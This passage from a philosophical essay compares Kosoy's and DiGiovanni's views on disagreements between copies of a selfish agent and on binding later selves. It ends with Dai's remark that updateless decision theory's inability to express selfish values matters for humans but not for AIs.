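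Kosoy sees both this kind of discounting and egoism among duplicates as disagreements between copies of a person, the first between copies at different times and the second between copies in different places. Both may describe human psychology accurately, but rational agents should be able to settle such disagreements by negotiating and become a single coherent agent.

The comparison is good for the egoist who hasn't yet entered the machine, because he can foresee the conflict and would gain by preventing it. It is weaker for the copy making the choice, because in Dai's example the other copy can't pass any of the pleasure back. If it could, they could agree that the chooser would give, and then divide the two units so that the chooser got 1.5 and the other got 0.5. Both would do better than if the chooser kept its one unit. Without a way to pass pleasure back, no agreement leaves the chooser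 with more than that one unit, so it has no selfish reason to negotiate.

DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, defends the later self here, as in Beauty's case. He argues that the later self chooses one act, not a whole sequence, so a bad sequence results from the decisions of two agents, neither of whom fully controlled it. He says that an earlier self who can bind the later one should do so, but that there is then no need for an updateless theory.

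DiGiovanni and Kosoy can therefore both tell the egoist to bind his copies if he can. They disagree about a copy that nobody has bound, and DiGiovanni's position seems stronger. Even if an earlier person would have wanted the copy to give, it doesn't follow that the copy now has a reason to, unless it cares about what that person wanted. Kosoy could reply that a rational agent would not have let itself get into this position. This is a criticism of the egoist for failing to prepare, which the copy can't change.

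Dai sees little sense in giving an AI selfish values, so he thinks UDT's inability to express them is harmless for AIs. But humans plausibly have such values already, and he thinks a decision theory for humans should perhaps be able to handle them.
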